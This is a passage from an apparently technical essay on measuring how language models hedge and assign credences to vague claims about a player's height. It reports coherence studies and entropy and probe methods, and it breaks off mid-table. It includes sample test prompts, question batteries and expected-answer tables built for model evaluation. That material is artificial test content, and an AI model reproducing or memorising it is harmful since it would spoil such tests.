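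In case B, "sort of tall" is wrong, because Dana is either the shortest player or the tallest. "Might be tall" would be right. In case C, "probably tall" is misleading because it suggests that the speaker lacks a measurement, as "I don't know" does in Dorr's example of the glass. An epistemicist who is 80% confident that a player of 187 cm is tall could defend "probably", but would have to admit that it would mislead most listeners.

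A speaker can also hedge by giving a less precise answer. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, point out that an unsure speaker can either mark a claim as doubtful, as in "Possibly the largest city in the US is Los Angeles", or make a vaguer claim that is more likely to be true. Their method samples many answers from a model and writes a claim broad enough to cover a group of them. For example, if the answers about the date of Brexit include 2020 and 2019, the new claim could cover both years.

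Borderline cases, unlike ignorance, tend to make speakers more precise. Someone who knows that Dana is 185 cm tall can avoid the word "tall" by saying "Dana is 185 cm, right in the middle of the squad". So a retreat to a vaguer claim suggests ignorance, while a switch from "tall" to the measurement suggests a borderline case. The switch is weak evidence if the prompt contains the measurement, since the model may only be repeating it.

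Hedging words and words of degree are hard to convert into numbers. Jiang and colleagues note that it is unclear how much uncertainty "likely" or "I guess" conveys. When Tabach had Claude Haiku 4.5 act on instructions to spend more time on a task, "moderately more" led to a median of 45%, lower than the 50% for "slightly more". Tabach suggests that the model may have taken "moderately" as a call for restraint. A tester shouldn't assume that a model means more by "moderately tall" than by "slightly tall".

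Research on models has mostly treated these words separately. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* covers words for probability, and Tabach covers words for degree. Neither has a model choose between "probably" and "sort of", so neither shows whether models use each in the right case. A tester could ask for a one-sentence description of Dana's height in cases B and C, without suggesting any hedges, and count how often each kind of word appears. The tester should also include the 200 cm player, since people sometimes use both kinds of word to sound polite.

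### Which format to use

An open question is best for testing how a model hedges when nobody prompts it to. "True or false" works for clear cases such as case A, and for reading next-word probabilities. To compare theories of credence, a tester should ask about each claim in a separate conversation, including "not tall" and the combined claims, and request a single number each time. "True, false or unknown" is a poor choice for any test that includes borderline cases.

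To find out whether a model distinguishes ignorance from indeterminacy, the tester can use a list that separates them. For case C, the prompt would be:

> The eleven players in a squad have heights of 170, 173, 176, 179, 182, 185, 188, 191, 194, 197 and 200 cm. Dana is equally likely to be the 185 cm player or the 200 cm player. The team sheet gives Dana's height as 185 cm. Claim: Dana is tall for this squad.
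>
> Which description fits the claim best?
>
> A. It is true.
> B. It is false.
> C. It is either true or false, and more information about Dana would show which.
> D. It is either true or false, but no further information would show which.
> E. It is neither simply true nor simply false.

Epistemicists would choose option D, and supervaluationists and degree theorists would choose option E, so the tester should accept both here. Option C is a mistake because the model already has Dana's height. In case B, option C is correct, and D and E are mistakes. The tester should also shuffle the options.

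None of these options fits case D, in which Dana may be either clearly tall or borderline. For mixed cases like this, two questions work better:

> The eleven players in a squad have heights of 170, 173, 176, 179, 182, 185, 188, 191, 194, 197 and 200 cm. Dana is equally likely to be the 185 cm player or the 200 cm player. The team sheet gives no height for Dana. Claim: Dana is tall for this squad.
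>
> 1. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that Dana is clearly tall or clearly not tall, rather than a borderline case?
> 2. Suppose Dana is not a borderline case. How likely is it that Dana is tall? If your first answer was 0%, write "not applicable".

The question in the prompt is about borderline cases instead of a "fact of the matter" because epistemicists think there is a fact of the matter even at 185 cm. They should answer the question about borderline cases the same way as everyone else. Asking whether there is a fact of the matter is still useful for finding out which theory a model's answers fit.

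If *s* is the answer to the first question and *r* the answer to the second, then

- the credence that Dana is clearly tall is s × r
- the credence that Dana is clearly not tall is s × (1 − r)
- the credence that Dana is borderline is 1 − s

| Case | s | r | Clearly tall | Clearly not tall | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| C | 0% | Not applicable | 0% | 0% | 100% |
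| D | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Two numbers are enough to tell all three cases apart. If a model answers 50% or 75% to the second question in case D, it has probably ignored the word "suppose" and given its overall credence that Dana is tall. The tester can check this by asking the second question alone in a new conversation.

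## Telling a calibrated hedge from an incoherent one

Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.35 to "Dana is tall for this squad" and 0.35 to "Dana is not tall for this squad". The complement sum is 0.70, but standard probability theory requires it to be 1. On Field's theory the answers can still be correct, because the missing 0.30 may be the model's credence that Dana is a borderline case. If the model instead gives 0.35 to "Dana's height is over 186 cm" and 0.35 to its negation, the answers are a mistake on every theory, because the claim is true or false whatever Dana's height is.

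A prompt can be written so that Field's reading predicts exact numbers. If the prompt gives Dana a 35% chance of being the 170 cm player, a 35% chance of being the 200 cm player and a 30% chance of being the 185 cm player, Field's believer answers 0.35 and 0.35, while an epistemicist splits the last 30% and answers 0.5 and 0.5. But if the prompt says that Dana is 185 cm tall, and 185 cm is a clear borderline height, Field's believer should answer 0 and 0. If a model answers 0.35 and 0.35 to this second prompt, that fits Field's theory only if the model doubts that 185 cm is borderline, so a tester has to ask about that too.

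### A battery of six questions

The conjunction question needs a second vague word. The prompt can add that the players' sprint times run from 3.00 to 3.50 seconds in even steps and that Dana's time is 3.25 seconds. The tester then asks for a credence in each of these claims, in separate conversations:

1. Dana is tall for this squad.
2. Dana is not tall for this squad.
3. Dana is tall or not tall for this squad.
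4. Dana is tall and not tall for this squad.
5. It is borderline whether Dana is tall for this squad.
6. Dana is tall and fast for this squad.

The table gives some possible answers for a Dana of 185 cm. It assumes that the model treats "fast" as it treats "tall".

| Tall | Not tall | Tall or not tall | Tall and not tall | Borderline | Tall and fast | Theory it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
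| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | Epistemicist |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Field |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.12 | Field, if the model doubts that 185 cm is borderline |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Smith, or Schiffer's vagueness-related belief |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 or 0 | Williams, if 185 cm counts as tall |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | None |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.12 | None |
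| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

On Field's theory, the credence that a claim is borderline can't exceed the shortfall, which is 1 minus the sum of the credences in the claim and its negation. A model that gives the claim and its negation 0.35 each but says the claim is certainly borderline breaks this rule, because the shortfall is only 0.3. It also breaks the rules of the other theories, which all require the credences in the claim and its negation to sum to 1.

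A model that answers 0.5 to everything matches Smith's predictions on five of the six questions and differs only on the one about borderline status. Matching most of a theory's predictions is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the theory.

### How incoherent models are on ordinary claims

Models also break the laws of probability when nothing is vague, so a tester has to measure that background first. Early evidence came from Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, who asked GPT-4 and three weaker models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as

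P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

All four models' sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's, with smaller deviations in the larger models. Always answering 0.5 would also break this identity, because the sum would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, not zero. When the researchers asked each question five times, the answers varied most near 0.5, where many answers about borderline claims will fall.

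In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (September 2026) tested whether two models follow the probability axioms. The models were Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Of the 160 test items, 100 were about whether one sentence follows from another and 60 were about what a medical abstract supports. Each item had three possible labels, such as "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction", and the prompt said that exactly one applied. The researchers asked whether each label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

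| System and readout | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum minus 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen, next-word probabilities | 0.293 | −0.264 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, stated numbers | 0.122 | +0.054 | 10 | 47 |

The researchers asked Jev every question twice to see how much of its deviation from 1 was random. A perfectly coherent system whose answers varied as much as Jev's would have deviated from 1 by only about 0.013, so most of Jev's deviation is systematic.

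The two Qwen rows are a reason for caution about inferring indeterminacy from a complement sum. On the same questions, the model's sum was below 1 with one readout and above 1 with the other. With next-word probabilities, the sum fell short of 1 by an average of 0.26 on items where the prompt ruled out a gap between the labels.

Some of that shortfall could still reflect vagueness, because the line between "entailment" and "neutral" is unclear. On the items about sentences, Qwen's deviations were larger where 100 human judges disagreed more (a correlation of 0.45). But Qwen's pairs of credences were no more coherent where it was confident. For "entailment", Qwen's average credence was 0.11 that the label applied and only 0.42 that it didn't. A model that mostly rejects a label should accept its negation, so these numbers look more like trouble with the negated question than recognition of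 a borderline case.

Newer and larger models can do much better. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), GPT-5's complement sums for the 2020 US election differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for people. The test was easy because GPT-5 could see its seven latest answers, and because the "negation" of "Trump wins Ohio" was "Biden wins Ohio", which left no "not" to process. GPT-5 still rated the conjunction as more probable than one of its parts in 18.8% of its conjunction judgments.

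### A check that every theory accepts

In October 2026, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z)

In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked each model for these four probabilities in separate conversations and compared its direct answer for the overall probability with the one its other answers implied.

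The comparison used log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), in which a gap of 0.1 near 50% is about 2.5 percentage points. Across 90 comparisons, GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap (0.08), followed by Claude Opus 5.5 (0.12), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest (0.37). Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps.

Potash also asked some items in three wordings, to separate random variation from lasting inconsistency. If σ² is the variance of an item's gap across wordings, averaging three wordings leaves a noise variance of σ²/3. Subtracting this from the average squared gap estimates the part that persists:

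persistent gap = √(average of (mean gap)² − σ²/3)

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26, but GLM's persistent gap was 0.11, while Gemini's was 0.28. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help much more with GLM than with Gemini. The estimates are rough because they come from 83 repeated comparisons.

All seven models nearly passed the simpler checks that probabilities sum to 1, with a median deviation of at most 0.02. So a current frontier model may have very little background deviation on clearly worded ordinary claims, which would make a large shortfall on "tall" stand out.

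The law of total probability is especially useful for testing vague claims because it holds on every theory in the table when the unknown is a height. In case D, Dana is equally likely to be 185 or 200 cm tall, so the credence in "tall" should be the average of the credences at the two heights. The answers that the epistemicist, Smith and Field require in case D all pass this check, and so does either of Williams's permitted credences if the believer treats 185 cm the same way throughout. A model that answers 0.35 at 185 cm and 0.99 at 200 cm should answer 0.67 in case D. If it answers 0.4 and noise doesn't explain the difference, it is incoherent whichever theory is right.

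### A worked diagnosis

In this invented example, a tester has 40 squads, each with a player whose height human judges call borderline. On average, the model gives 0.36 to "tall" and 0.34 to "not tall", which sum to 0.70, or 0.30 short of 1.

The matched ignorance items use the same players and the K class, but the prompt leaves out the class's exact minimum height. The average answers are 0.45 and 0.43, which add up to 0.88, a shortfall of 0.12 from 1. The two shortfalls differ by 0.18.

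The tester asks every question five times. Suppose that repeated answers to one question have a standard deviation of 0.10. The noise in the results is then:

- 0.10 / √5 = 0.045 for an average of five answers
- 0.045 × √2 = 0.063 for a shortfall, which uses two averages
- 0.063 × √2 = 0.089 for the difference between two shortfalls

For a single squad, a difference of 0.18 is only twice the noise and could easily be chance. With 40 squads, the tester can calculate the standard error from the spread of the differences, which includes real variation between squads. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of their average is 0.20 / √40 = 0.032, and the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.24. The tester can also check the result with a permutation test, as Li and Potash both did. This test randomly flips the sign of each squad's difference, repeats this thousands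 of times, and counts how often the average is at least 0.18.

The tester should average the signed shortfalls rather than the absolute deviations, so that positive and negative errors cancel. With one answer per question, noise alone would give a perfectly coherent model an average absolute deviation of about 0.11, almost as large as the 0.12 on the K-class items.

Next, the tester repeats both questions along the graded series.

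| Height | Share of judges who say "borderline" | Shortfall for "tall" | Shortfall for "K class" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 cm | 0 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 179 cm | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 185 cm | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 191 cm | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 200 cm | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

A rise and fall in the "tall" column alone would be weak evidence, because incoherence can peak wherever a model is unsure. Li and colleagues found that Jev's average deviation was 0.142 for its least confident answers and 0.018 for its most confident. The K-class column also peaks in the middle here. The more important result is that the difference peaks too and follows the judges' labels.

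This model responds to something about borderline cases of "tall" that is absent from the K class, but its credences don't fit Field's theory. If it gives 0.90 to "it is borderline", Field's theory requires a shortfall of at least 0.90, and the model's is 0.30. An epistemicist would expect both shortfalls to be zero. The model probably distinguishes the borderline cases but gives them a credence that none of the theories allows.

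If the model had given 0.25 to "borderline" and passed the other questions in the battery, its answers would fit Field's theory for someone who doubts that 185 cm is borderline. The tester could then say that the model misjudges the boundary, but not that it is incoherent.

Subtracting the background is an approximation because it assumes the model makes the same errors on both kinds of claim. A larger background makes that assumption riskier.

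### Other causes of the same pattern

The most troublesome alternative is that the model treats "not tall" as meaning "short". Its credences in "tall" and "not tall" would then both be low in the middle of the series, and the shortfall in their sum would follow the judges' labels. The K class can't detect this, because "not in the K class" has no similar second meaning. The tester should add "Dana is short for this squad" and "It is not the case that Dana is tall for this squad". If the model's credence in "not tall" follows its credence in "short", and its credences in "tall" and the longer negation sum to 1, the shortfall came from the wording.

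A model may also mishandle negation in general. The K class catches much of this, but rewording the negative question doesn't always fix it. Li and colleagues asked whether the label was "either" of the other two, which means the same as "not" the first. Qwen's next-word probabilities fell short of 1 by 0.33 with this wording, compared with 0.26 with "not", so the word "not" wasn't the main problem.

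Rounding can hide a shortfall in the complement sum. If a model rounds credences of 0.35 in a statement and 0.35 in its negation to 0.5 each, they sum to exactly 1 and the model looks like an epistemicist. In Li's test, 70% of Qwen's 960 stated answers were either 0.05 or 0.95, and the rest took only six other values. Testing heights away from the middle helps expose a model that defaults to 0.5. Asking for two decimal places is easy, but the model can still give round numbers.

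Other content in the conversation can change the sums. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) had 15 models forecast stock returns and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning at the models' stated probabilities. For the model they studied most closely, GPT-OSS-120B, asking about all 14 events at once nearly removed the incoherence, while irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased it. Averaging five repeats helped little because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. The tester should therefore ask "tall" and "not tall" in separate conversations with otherwise identical prompts, and shouldn't expect repetition to remove the background incoherence.

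Training can remove a shortfall in the sum of a model's credences in a claim and its negation, along with the information the shortfall carried. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained a small Qwen model with a penalty whenever the sum was not 1. The median deviation on new claims fell from 0.47 to 0.006. But half of the training runs went wrong, with some models answering 0.5 to everything and others giving extreme answers that were consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth. Adding a reward for accuracy on known facts mostly prevented this. Even with that reward, a model trained this way may give credences that sum to 1 for a borderline player simply because of the penalty.

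Researchers can have the same effect afterwards by rescaling a model's answers. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) found that an older 9-billion-parameter model's probabilities for a dice event and its complement missed a sum of 1 by about 0.13. They reduced this error almost to zero by dividing each answer by the pair's sum. That is reasonable for dice, but it would turn 0.35 and 0.35 into 0.5 and 0.5, erasing the shortfall from 1 that Field's theory is about, so the tester should keep the raw answers.

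Sums above 1 fit none of the theories in the battery. A defender of the model could still cite the weak reading that Alxatib and Pelletier proposed for people, on which a player is tall if at least one acceptable cut-off makes them tall. A borderline player is then both tall and not tall, and the complement sum can rise to 2. A tester should be slow to accept this defence, because Jev's sums above 1 appeared on items that had nothing to do with height and whose prompts ruled out overlapping labels.

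### Choosing the theory before the test

With the weak reading available, someone can excuse any complement sum on a borderline claim. A sum below 1 fits Field's view, a sum of exactly 1 fits epistemicism, and a sum above 1 fits the weak reading. Someone who chooses among these explanations after seeing the answers can never find a model incoherent on such a claim.

The remedy is to write down one theory, the readout, the test items and the passing scores before collecting any answers. For Field's theory, with players whom nearly all judges call borderline, the plan might say:

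- The shortfall for "tall" exceeds the shortfall for the K class by at least 0.5.
- The credence in "borderline" is no more than 0.1 above the shortfall.
- "Tall or not tall" gets at least 0.9, and "tall and not tall" gets at most 0.1.
- The shortfall for clearly tall and clearly short players is below 0.1.

The model in the worked example fails under this plan because its difference is only 0.18. The thresholds are partly arbitrary, but the tester can't change them to make a failing result pass. A tester who wants to explore should use half of the squads to look for patterns and the other half to test them.

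Choosing a theory in advance makes every verdict conditional on that theory. A model that gave perfect epistemicist answers would fail a test based on Field's theory, even though its answers were coherent. Researchers can test several theories separately, but each added theory gives the model another chance to pass by luck, so the plan has to require stronger evidence. A fixed plan can also miss a sensible pattern that no philosopher has described.

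A measure chosen in advance can turn out to be a poor one, too. Before training anything, Dragonevskiy registered a rule to close the project if the models' median incoherence was below 0.05. All four models scored below it. Dragonevskiy reported this result unchanged, labelled the larger failures found afterwards as exploratory, and registered new criteria for the next experiments instead of stopping. Later analysis showed that the largest model scored near zero while giving near-certain answers on most items, so the original measure had partly rewarded overconfidence. Changing course was reasonable, and readers can judge that decision because the first rule is on record.

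### Whether models have to be coherent at all

All of this treats incoherence as a fault. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, consider the objection that it isn't one. A model that has only learned to predict text is supposed to match its training data, and people's writing is full of contradictions, so a good prediction of it will be incoherent too. On this view, the norms of rationality don't apply to a toaster, and they don't apply to such a model either.

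Dragonevskiy gives a simple mathematical version. Suppose half of all authors write that a claim is true and half that it is false, but 60% of those who write formally say it is true, compared with 40% of those who write casually. A perfect predictor of text assigns the claim a probability of 0.6 when the question is formal and 0.4 when it is casual. Its predictions are correct, but they depend on style, which has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

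The objection is particularly strong for vague claims. In the line-up experiment, 46.1% of students accepted that the 180 cm man was "tall", 25.0% that he was "not tall", and 44.7% that he was "tall and not tall". A model that reproduced the first two rates would have a complement sum of 0.71 and a shortfall of 0.29, close to the 0.30 in the worked example, even if it did not represent the claim as indeterminate. The battery can detect this imitation because the model would also reproduce the 44.7% rate for "tall and not tall", where Field's theory requires 0.

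Hofweber and colleagues accept the objection for models that have only learned to predict text. They reply that further training often rewards truthful answers, and that a model's internal states can then come to aim at truth. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so they are a failure in such a model. The reply depends on whether the training rewards truth or only what human raters believe to be true, and the researchers acknowledge this difficulty.

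They also define a model's credence in a claim, so that the laws of probability have something to apply to:

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

The probabilities are for the model's reply to "Is it the case that p?", excluding evasive replies. Under this definition, the credences in p and not-p need not sum to 1, because each comes from a separate question. The definition therefore allows both incoherence and Field's shortfall.

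Hofweber and colleagues use an accuracy argument to show that these credences should obey the laws of probability. Each credence receives a penalty equal to its squared distance from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If exactly one of "tall" and "not tall" is true, credences of 0.35 in each give a total penalty of 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545, whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 in each give a total of 0.50, so they are more accurate in either case.

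The argument assumes that one of the two claims is true, which philosophers dispute for borderline cases. If neither is true, both count as 0. The penalty for 0.35 and 0.35 is then 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245, while the penalty for 0.5 and 0.5 is still 0.50. Betting arguments rely on the same assumption. Someone who buys bets on "tall" and "not tall" at 0.35 each pays 0.70 and is sure to collect 1 if exactly one bet must win, but loses the 0.70 if Dana is borderline and neither bet pays. These arguments can therefore show that a model should be coherent about the K class, but not that its credences in a borderline claim and its negation should sum to 1, unless we assume bivalence.

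Even a model that is subject to these norms may break them for reasons largely unrelated to its beliefs. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that a failure can come from the wording of a question rather than a lack of ability. Hofweber and colleagues add that a model may contradict itself because it faithfully learned contradictory training text. They suggest training models on text whose consistency researchers control, to show how much of the incoherence comes from the text.

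The practical case for coherence doesn't depend on settling any of this. Suppose a model's credence is 0.35 for both "Dana is tall" and "Dana is not tall." A coach's software would leave Dana out if it selects only players for whom the credence in "tall" is above 0.5, but would include Dana if it rejects only those for whom the credence in "not tall" is above 0.5.

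## Using repeated sampling and internal activations

The battery relies on numbers the model states. Repeated sampling instead measures how much the model's answers vary, and a probe uses its internal activations. Researchers have developed both methods mainly on questions with one right answer, so it is not obvious that either can distinguish case B from case C.

### Entropy and its two parts

Suppose a tester asks "Is Dana tall for this squad?" a hundred times and the model answers "yes" fifty times. By the formula given earlier for verdicts, these answers have a predictive entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. A model might split its answers evenly in case B because it doesn't know Dana's height, and in case C because 185 cm is borderline, so the entropy is the same in both. Entropy can also be zero in case C, because a model that always applies a cut-off of 183 cm answers "yes"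 every time, even though the usage of "tall" doesn't favour that cut-off over 187 cm. For longer answers, researchers often calculate semantic entropy, which is the entropy after grouping answers with the same meaning, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10".

A standard formula splits the entropy into two parts. It needs several versions of a model, for example from separate training runs:

entropy of the averaged answers = average entropy of each version + mutual information

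The mutual information is the part that comes from disagreement between the versions. With two versions, the same total can arise in very different ways:

| "Yes" from version 1 | "Yes" from version 2 | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The average entropy is usually read as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, because versions that give different answers can't all have learned the right one. In the squad example, the measures give nearly the opposite result. The prompt in case B states the odds, so every version should say "yes" half the time, and the mutual information is 0 even though a measurement is missing. In case C, one version may have learned a cut-off of 183 cm and the other 187 cm, so the mutual information is 1 even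 though both versions have Dana's height. An epistemicist could accept the result for case C, since the versions disagree about where an unknown line falls, but not the result for case B. The formula detects gaps in what a model learned in training, whereas the measurement in case B is missing from the prompt.

The split is also hard to calculate because it requires a probability distribution over the model's parameters. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that language models have an enormous number of parameters, which outsiders often can't access. Researchers sometimes use a few unrelated models in place of that distribution.

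### Rewriting the question

Clarification methods vary the question instead of the model. In one that Hou and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model writes several precise versions of an unclear question and then answers each. The same formula applies, with rewrites in place of model versions, but what its two parts measure is swapped. Disagreement between answers to different rewrites means that the question was unclear, and variation among answers to the same rewrite means that the model doesn't know the answer.

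For the squad, the rewrites could replace "tall" with "over 180 cm", "over 183 cm", "over 186 cm" and "over 190 cm". An ideal model would then give these results:

| Case | Average "yes" | Total entropy | Within rewrites | Across rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (170 or 200 cm) | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (185 cm) | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D (185 or 200 cm) | 75% | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

This separates the cases correctly. It is in effect the cut-off test from the control design, repeated with four cut-offs. The numbers depend heavily on which cut-offs the tester chooses. If all four were below 185 cm, the disagreement in case C would disappear, and a cut-off of 205 cm would make even the 200 cm player look unclear. The tester should therefore choose cut-offs from the heights that human judges call borderline.

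The method also can't distinguish "tall" from the K class, which has an exact minimum height that the prompt leaves out. Rewrites that guess different minimums would disagree about a 185 cm player in both cases.

### Why several correct answers defeat the usual measures

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why measures based on the spread of answers work well in most published tests and fail elsewhere. They contrast two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several, some more likely than others. If p* is the true distribution over correct answers and p is the model's distribution, they define

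total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

The first term is the entropy of the correct answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is treated as the model's ignorance.

When only one answer is correct, entropy is a good guide to ignorance. A model that spreads its probability over many answers can't have given much to the right one. Low entropy is less conclusive, since a model can be confidently wrong, but this can't happen often if the model is accurate on average.

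When a question has several correct answers, a model's entropy no longer tracks its divergence from the true distribution. Suppose a model gives two answers 50% each, so that its entropy is 1 bit. If only one answer is correct, the divergence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, but if both are correct and equally likely, it is 0. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no calculation from it alone can show how ignorant the model is. Mutual information has the same problem. Two versions of the model that are each certain of a different answer disagree as much as possible, but their average may match the true distribution exactly.

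To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took two existing sets of questions that have several answers each and estimated the distributions from how often the facts appear in English Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. The resulting sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, have 468 and 2,553 questions. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, treating each question as having one answer.

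Each score below is the chance that a measure correctly ranks two questions by the model's ignorance, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

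On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many of the measures ranked the model's ignorance in the wrong order more than half the time.

The proof is sound, but the scores depend on a debatable definition of ignorance. A model that always names Elsa is always correct, but under this definition it is still highly ignorant because it should have named Anna a third of the time.

Case C has no obvious true distribution. A tester could use the share of people who call Dana tall, but that share measures how people answer, not how often the claim is true. A supervaluationist would say that neither "tall" nor "not tall" is correct. The scores therefore don't apply to vagueness, but a simpler version of the argument does. If a model says "yes" half the time in both B and C, no statistic calculated from those answers can distinguish the cases.

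The tester has to change what the model is choosing between. One way is to have the model choose repeatedly among the five descriptions offered earlier, which included "more information about Dana would show which" and "neither simply true nor simply false". A model that understands both cases would consistently choose one description in case B and another in case C. The entropy would be zero in both cases, so the tester would tell them apart by which description the model chose.

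### Adding a signal for ambiguity

If spread-out answers can come from ambiguity, it should help to know which questions are ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested this with six uncertainty measures, five models and three sets of questions. One ambiguous question is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", to which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are accepted answers.

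They trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and weighted the two by how ambiguous a question was. The weights came from the ambiguity labels in the data in one version and from a classifier's output in another. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. A score of 1 means that rejecting answers from most to least uncertain removes all the errors before any correct answers, and 0 means that it works no better than rejecting answers at random.

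| Measure and questions | Measure alone | With labels | With classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Mutual information, AmbigQA | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Mutual information, TriviaQA | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

The mutual information here comes from repeatedly prompting one model with its own earlier answers. It was meant to separate ignorance from ambiguity, but it was nearly useless on the ambiguous questions.

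Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that the classifier beat the labels because it gives degrees of ambiguity instead of a yes or no. That seems unlikely to explain the last row, where the labels didn't help at all and the classifier nearly tripled the score. The classifier was only moderately good at detecting ambiguity, and it received uncertainty measures as input, so it may have been predicting errors directly. The labels are a fairer test, and they brought small gains.

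The third set of questions is closer to vagueness. It contains yes-or-no questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" Both answers count as correct, so every model scored 100% on these questions. A test that treated case C this way would accept both "tall" and "not tall", so a model could never get a borderline case wrong.

### A probe for missing details

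In the medical study *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report much better detection using activations. They had a language model such as GPT-4o rewrite clear exam questions to leave out clinical details, use broader terms or include a mild contradiction. They then trained a linear probe to tell the clear questions from the rewritten ones, using a model's activations just before it answers.

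Across four open models and three test sets, the probe ranked an unclear question above a clear one between 89% and 99.99% of the time. Semantic entropy did so only 45% to 62% of the time. When the probe flagged a question as unclear, the researchers replaced it with the clear original to simulate the user supplying the missing details. This raised the models' accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on average.

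The near-perfect detection may partly reflect style. A language model wrote all the unclear questions and none of the clear ones, so a probe could succeed by recognising the rewriter's wording or the shorter text. On AmbigQA, where people's own questions happened to be ambiguous, Staliūnaitė and colleagues got only 0.71 to 0.73 using activations from a Llama model the same size as one in the medical study. In an earlier study they discuss, which compared questions with rewritten versions, the signal was strongest in the early layers. These layers mostly process individual words, which suggests that the probe had learned surface form.

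Liu and colleagues call some of their rewrites vague, meaning that details are missing. "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" becomes answerable once the patient describes the pain and any other conditions. This resembles case B, so a probe that had learned to detect missing details should respond to case B but not to case C. The team-sheet prompts would be a good check because they differ very little in length or style.

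### What contrast-consistent search assumes

Activations can contain information that sampling misses. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a very small Qwen model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a maths question, so the entropy of its answers is low, but its activations lie close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

The best-known method for finding a model's beliefs in its activations without labelled examples is contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues published in 2023. It takes pairs of statements, such as "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Latvia", and trains a probe to give each statement a number between 0 and 1. If q is the number for a claim and q′ the number for its negation, training minimises a penalty that Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, write as

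(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²

The first term penalises numbers that don't sum to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, since otherwise a probe could output 0.5 for everything. The table applies the formula to credences from earlier sections.

| q | q′ | Where the credences come from | First term | Second term | Penalty |
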